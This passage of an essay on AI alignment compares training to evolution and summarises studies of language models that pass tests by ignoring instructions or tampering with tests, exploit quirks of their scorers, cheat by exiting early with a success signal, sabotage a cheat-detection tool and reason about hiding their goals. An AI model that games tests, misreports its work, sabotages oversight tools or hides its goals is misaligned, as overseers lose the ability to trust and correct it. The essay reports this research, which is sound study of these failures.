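Language models are closer to the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Developers train them to write software partly by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, as a proxy for doing what the user asked. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that separates passing the tests from following the user's instructions. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks.

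We would expect this if training had taught the model to pass tests. However, on a set of shorter problems, a stricter instruction against cheating nearly eliminated it in GPT-5. A person who craves sugar doesn't stop craving it when asked to, so the model may have had a habit, or a mistaken idea of what the user wanted, rather than a goal. Zhou and Ackerman found in 2026 that language models can also state consistent preferences without working harder to satisfy them.

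Another experiment from 2025 tested whether a model can learn to seek high marks from its scorer for their own sake. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a language model on invented research reports describing 52 quirks of the automatic systems that score such models' answers, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also exploited the other five, though they had never rewarded it for doing so. The model seems to have learned to do whatever the scorer was supposed to rate highly, rather than just a list of habits.

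Marks and colleagues planted this goal deliberately, so their experiment shows that training can produce it, but not how often it would arise by accident. But it also exposes a weakness in the comparison with humans. The model had read about the scorer, so it could pursue the scorer's approval directly, whereas no early human could pursue genetic fitness. Someone reasoning strictly from evolution would have expected the model to love chocolate instead. The result is not reassuring for developers, who want useful recipes rather than high scores, but it is an example of the outer alignment problem, which human desires do not illustrate.

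Alarming results also came from training in which nobody had asked for an unwanted goal. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that means success. They then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing ones on which these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real ones.

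They then repeated the training with one change, a line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

This result partly supports each side in the dispute about evolution. Training rewarded passing tests, but the model also became disposed to sabotage and deceive, which is a much larger divergence than running past a coin. Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected something like this, while someone who thought that training simply instils what it rewards would not. But the two versions of the model earned their rewards by the same tricks and ended with very different dispositions. A theory based only on what a process selects for cannot explain that difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats,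 and the extra line changed what cheating implied about its own character. This explanation depends on how language models learn, which Pope wanted people to study, and nothing in the history of genes would have suggested it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of further training the model on conversations in which it earns rewards for behaving well. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations but often still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks. Their one-line instruction worked better, but they knew to add it because they had already seen what happened without it.
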